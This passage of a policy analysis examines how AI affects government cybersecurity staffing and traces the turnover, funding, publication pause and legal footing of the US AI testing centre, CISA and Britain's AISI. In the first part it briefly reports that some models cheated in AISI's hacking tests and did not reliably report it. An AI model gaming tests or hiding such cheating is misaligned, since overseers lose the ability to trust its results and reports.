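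In both exercises, though, the models took over only the searching. People still had to work out which findings were real, which is the part of the work that needs the most experience.

Suppose a security flaw takes eight hours of searching, testing and writing the patch, plus two hours for an expert to decide whether the flaw is real, how serious it is and whether the repair is safe. If AI does the eight-hour part ten times as fast, the whole job takes 2.8 hours instead of ten, and a team of five can do what about 18 people did before. Making that part a hundred times as fast would only cut the job to 2.08 hours, because the expert would still need two hours.

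If the scanners also find ten times as many flaws, the work rises from ten hours to 28, and the expert's share from two hours to 20. The government then needs nearly three times as many staff as before it had the tools, and ten times as much expert judgement. Whether AI reduces the need for specialists therefore depends on which grows faster, the speed of each repair or the number of flaws that need human review. In 2026 the number of flaws was growing very quickly. This may change once the models have found most of the old mistakes, or once people trust them to do the judging as well. Models have improved so fast that routine flaws may soon take less than two hours of an expert's time. But in AISI's tests of hacking ability, some models cheated and did not reliably report it, so there is good reason to keep a person in charge of anything important.

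This means the kind of specialist recruited matters more than the number. Tech Force, CyberCorps and the 33 per cent goal all favour beginners, who traditionally did the searching and testing that AI now does well. People who can tell when a model is wrong are scarce, and most of them learned to do so through years of routine work. A government could hire only experts, but every other employer wants them too. It could instead train beginners by having them check AI findings with an experienced colleague, which slows that colleague down at first. A two-year tour allows little time for this, because engineers may leave just as they become able to work alone.

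## Why do government AI security teams lose staff or authority?

Hiring specialists does a government little good if they soon leave or are not allowed to publish what they find. The United States has had both problems. CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models, lost two directors in 2026 and some of its freedom to publish. CISA, which leads the defence of civilian federal networks, lost about a third of its staff.

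### Three names in three years

The Commerce Department set up the centre inside NIST in November 2023, under President Biden, as the US AI Safety Institute. Congress never passed a law to create it. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025, soon after President Trump took office. The institute had no part in that month's AI summit in Paris, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025).

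The new administration first planned to keep "safety" in the institute's name, and an early draft of its press release gave the institute largely the same duties as before. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced a name without the word on 3 June 2025, but the institute kept most of its duties. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, described the change as a continuation of the institute's core mission. That description was fair for the next ten months, while CAISI continued testing models and began work on standards for AI agents.

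The trouble began in April 2026, when the Commerce Department picked a former Anthropic researcher to run the centre and dropped him within days. The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026) noted that Anthropic was in a dispute with the administration because it had refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology. The timing suggests his former employer was the reason, but doesn't prove it. The job went to Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science. At about the same time, Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage the centre: Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director.

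Fall resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official said everyone had understood from the start that the appointment was temporary (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Arvind Raman became acting head two weeks after the announcement that he had been confirmed as NIST's director (NIST, 2026). Commerce officials expected to name a permanent head of the centre within weeks.

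Sixteen weeks later they had not done so, according to an Associated Press story that ABC News carried on 8 November. By then the centre had been renamed CAISSI, with "Super Intelligence" in its name. The story also reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research and that its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Two former officials described the request, speaking anonymously to protect current staff. In October, Reuters had relayed an account from the news site The Information of a more specific plan for three senior officials to move to the White House and report to Kratsios and Cairncross.

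The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre, but issued a statement mentioning Trump's new Super Intelligence Force and a report on AI risks that the president had commissioned from outside advisers. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads a task force that has 120 days, until about early February 2027, to analyse the risks and opportunities of AI. A White House official had been more direct with The Information, saying that poor coordination with the Commerce Department showed why the centre's leaders should work closer to the people deciding AI policy.

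### What the centre stopped publishing

In June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out the president's latest executive order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* connected the pause with the dispute over which agency should test models. Questions from Congress had begun by the end of that month, although the Associated Press dates the first ones to August. In a letter of 26 June, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican like the president, asked Kratsios and Cairncross about the reported pause (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He wanted the centre to publish as much as possible, arguing that its research helps companies that develop models and tests.

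But the centre still publishes some guidance and test results. In October it jointly issued *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026), and in November NIST released its draft guide to measuring uplift, which is open for comment until 22 February 2027. The centre's home page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that appeared in mid-June. In an August letter to the Commerce Department, Khanna (2026) cited a preliminary assessment that the centre and Britain's AISI had published in July of another Chinese model, Kimi K3.

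Both assessments concern Chinese models. In late 2024, by contrast, the American and British institutes published joint tests of models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The pause therefore seems to apply mainly to results about American models. This leaves a serious gap for buyers, because a hospital can read the government's view of a Chinese model's weaknesses but has no comparable report on the American product it is more likely to buy.

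The official reason for the pause has also become less convincing. In August, officials finished the framework for testing frontier models, but in November the Associated Press still described the reports as stopped.

### Ten million dollars a year

The centre's budget has hardly changed since Congress first funded it. An appendix to Egan and colleagues' *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* tracks the funding up to November 2025, and Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) gives the later figures.

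| US financial year | Money for the centre |
|---|---|
| 2024 | Up to $10 million from Congress, plus a separate $10 million award |
| 2025 | $10 million, because Congress extended the previous year's budget |
| 2026 | Up to $10 million |
| 2027 to 2032 | $20 million a year, if a House bill becomes law and Congress then provides the money |

The extra award in 2024 was worth less than its face value because it came from a federal fund for modernising government technology, which agencies usually have to repay in full over five years. By November 2025 NIST had received almost 60 per cent of the money and had already repaid 20 per cent. Egan and colleagues found it unclear which account NIST was using for the repayments. If it was using the centre's own appropriation, the award was in effect an advance on the centre's later budgets.

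There seems to be no regular public count of the centre's staff, but its budget limits how many people it can employ. Egan and colleagues put the full cost of an employee at $342,000 a year, based on a salary of $190,000 plus benefits and overheads. At that rate, the centre's $10 million budget would pay for 29 people if it spent nothing on computing, travel or contracts. If it spent about 58 per cent on staff, as they recommend, it could afford 17. AISI, the British institute, had about 250 people in August 2025 and has about eight times the budget, roughly £60 million a year.

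Egan and colleagues proposed $59.2 million a year for the American centre. This would cover 100 staff, including ten cyber specialists and ten biologists, as well as $5 million of computing power and $20 million for contracts, grants, events and travel. The centre would still be smaller than AISI, although most frontier developers are American.

### CISA loses a third of its staff

CISA is a much larger organisation, with a budget of around $3 billion. It had about 3,400 staff at the start of 2025 and about 2,400 by the end of the year. Some took the government's offers to resign with pay, and others lost their jobs or moved to different work. In an internal memo that reporters obtained in November 2025, the acting director put the vacancy rate at about 40 per cent in key areas.

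The agency's leaders also changed often. Jen Easterly, its Senate-confirmed director, left in January 2025. Bridget Bean then served as acting director, followed by Madhu Gottumukkala and, from February 2026, Nick Andersen. An acting director can run an agency day to day, but staff and companies have less reason to rely on the plans of someone who may leave within six months.

CISA ended its funding for the centre through which American states, cities and counties share warnings about cyber-attacks, so they now have to pay for membership to get the full service. It also stopped supporting a similar centre for election offices and cancelled contracts with outside red teamers, though it said its own red team continued to work.

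The loss of the Cyber Safety Review Board may prove the most damaging. The board, which CISA supported, investigated major cyber incidents and published what had gone wrong. In early 2025 the administration dismissed its members while they were examining Salt Typhoon, a Chinese campaign against American telephone companies. Egan and colleagues acknowledge that the board was slow. It had completed only three major investigations since 2021, its members worked part-time, and it could not compel companies to hand over evidence. They want a stronger version for AI incidents, with full-time members and subpoena power. No comparable body currently investigates attacks that use AI.

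Other harm is harder to measure, because nobody can count the break-ins that a larger CISA would have prevented. The agency still started scanning government code with Mythos in the summer of 2026. But the White House gave it extra work in June 2026, and the rural hospitals it is now supposed to help will probably be the first to notice the missing staff.

### Four causes

A weak legal basis, uncertain funding, political control and leadership turnover could each explain some of the loss of staff or authority. Comparing the two American bodies with AISI makes it easier to separate these explanations.

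| | CAISSI | CISA | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Decision of the commerce secretary | Act of Congress, 2018 | Decision of ministers |
| Money | Flat at about $10 million | About $3 billion, with large cuts proposed in 2025 | About £60 million, with more promised |
| Leaders | Two directors gone in 2026, then an acting head | Three acting directors in just over a year | Same chair since 2023 |
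| What happened | Lost some control over publication | Lost about a third of its staff | Grew |

**Weak legal basis.** A law protects a body's existence much better than its staffing. One commerce secretary created the centre, and another renamed it and invited White House officials to help run it, all without a vote in Congress. That would have been harder if a law had fixed the centre's name, duties and place in government. But CISA has had such a law since 2018 and still lost a third of its staff, while AISI has grown without one. The European Union's AI Office also has strong legal powers but struggles to hire.

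CAISI is small because its funding is uncertain. For 2026, the president asked Congress to cut NIST's whole budget by almost a third, the House proposed a smaller cut, and the Senate proposed a slight increase, with $6 million for the centre. Congress eventually approved up to $10 million for the centre. A manager who does not know whether next year's budget will be $6 million or $10 million can hardly promise a researcher a three-year project. But the centre's budget did not fall in 2026, so money cannot explain why it stopped reporting on American models.

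**Political control** has the strongest evidence. Administration officials ordered the pause in the reports and decided to drop the new director in April. A Commerce Department directive of 19 August also removed commitments to protect scientific work against suppression, delay or alteration, according to a letter that the Senate Banking Committee (2026) published in September. That letter and another from Senator Wyden's office (2026) were mainly about census and economic data, but the department also oversees NIST, as the second letter notes. There is no public evidence that anyone has altered one of the centre's findings, but the directive makes it harder for staff to object if someone tries.

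Turnover is partly a result of political control, since the administration removed the April appointee, but it also does harm of its own. When the centre became CAISI in June 2025, NIST had acting heads in several senior posts, including its chief financial officer, its chief counsel and the director of its standards coordination office. NIST also had an acting director, Craig Burkhardt, before Raman. Raman now has two full-time jobs, and a temporary head is in a weak position to argue with the White House about publishing a report. AISI has also had some turnover, as its chief scientist was looking for a successor in 2026, but Ian Hogarth has been there since the beginning.

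### Would a law help?

On 25 June 2026 the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill to establish the centre in law. The bill, sponsored by the Republican Jay Obernolte, would rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation and authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Obernolte called this "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. He also withdrew an amendment to remove a cap on the number of "critical technical experts" the centre could hire. Brian Babin, the committee's Republican chairman, supported a higher figure but did not want to endanger the bill.

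With the costs and division of spending that Egan and colleagues suggest, $20 million would pay for about 34 staff and $100 million for about 169. Only the larger sum would bring the centre close to AISI's size.

The full House does not appear to have voted on the bill by early December. Obernolte was also working with Lori Trahan, a Democrat, on a broader draft that would combine the centre's legal status with limits on state AI laws. Combining the two could delay the centre's part, because members who agree about testing models may disagree strongly about overriding state laws.

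The bill would authorise spending only up to a limit. Even if it passes, Congress will still have to appropriate the money, normally every year. To make the centre's funding secure, Congress would have to appropriate money that stays available for several years. British spending reviews come closer to this because they set ministries' budgets for several years at a time, though a later government can reopen them.

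Formal independence addresses political control more directly. But a legal duty to publish unclassified results on AI models would probably do more for CAISI than moving it out of the Commerce Department. The Associated Press compares AI testing with the government's car crash tests, whose results the public can read. The agency that runs the crash tests belongs to an ordinary federal department, but Congress requires that department to give buyers information about how well cars protect people. With a similar law for AI, officials could still delay a report, but they would have to break or stretch the law to do it.

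Protecting the director from dismissal looks less promising. In May 2025 the Supreme Court let President Trump remove members of two federal boards while their lawsuits continued, even though they had such protection. Congressional oversight also has limits. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, complained in the committee Democrats' *Lofgren Requests Answers to Outstanding Oversight Requests* (2026) that the Commerce Department had not formally answered any of her requests in nearly two years. As a member of the minority, she cannot issue a subpoena alone, whereas a duty to publish would apply regardless of who asked for the information.

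### The case for staying close to politicians

Some people think that moving CAISI closer to the president could give it more prominence and perhaps more money, according to the Associated Press. There is a good case for the move, since expert findings need to reach officials before they decide. In June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models even though, by Anthropic's account, CAISI researchers rated their safeguards highly. Daily contact between the centre's head and the president's advisers might have prevented that. However, CAISI was already part of the Commerce Department, and being in the same department as the decision-makers did not ensure that they listened to its researchers.

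AISI is also close to politicians, and it shows that this closeness does not have to silence a testing body. It sits inside a ministry, and ministers can rename it or change its priorities as easily as Lutnick did with CAISI. In 2025 they changed its name and ruled out work on bias. This closeness has also brought it money, a faster way to hire, and direct contact with ministers' advisers. It has continued to publish unwelcome results about powerful companies, including the December report that OpenAI's models had beaten its hardest cyber range.

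AISI's independence has been tested less severely than that of its American counterpart, though, because the companies it examines are mostly American. A bad result rarely embarrasses British ministers or damages an industry they see as a national asset. The White House has much more at stake when its own centre finds a serious weakness in an American model. The centre is also meant to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad, and a harsh report on an American product could give foreign regulators a reason to act.

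How a team reports to political leaders also matters. AISI's staff work for one ministry, whose minister answers to Parliament for what they do. CAISI's staff formally work for the Commerce Department but also report informally to the White House, so an outsider cannot tell who decided to hold back a report. A written rule could keep the speed of this arrangement and remove some of the doubt. The White House would see the results first, and the centre would publish the unclassified ones after a fixed period, such as 60 days.
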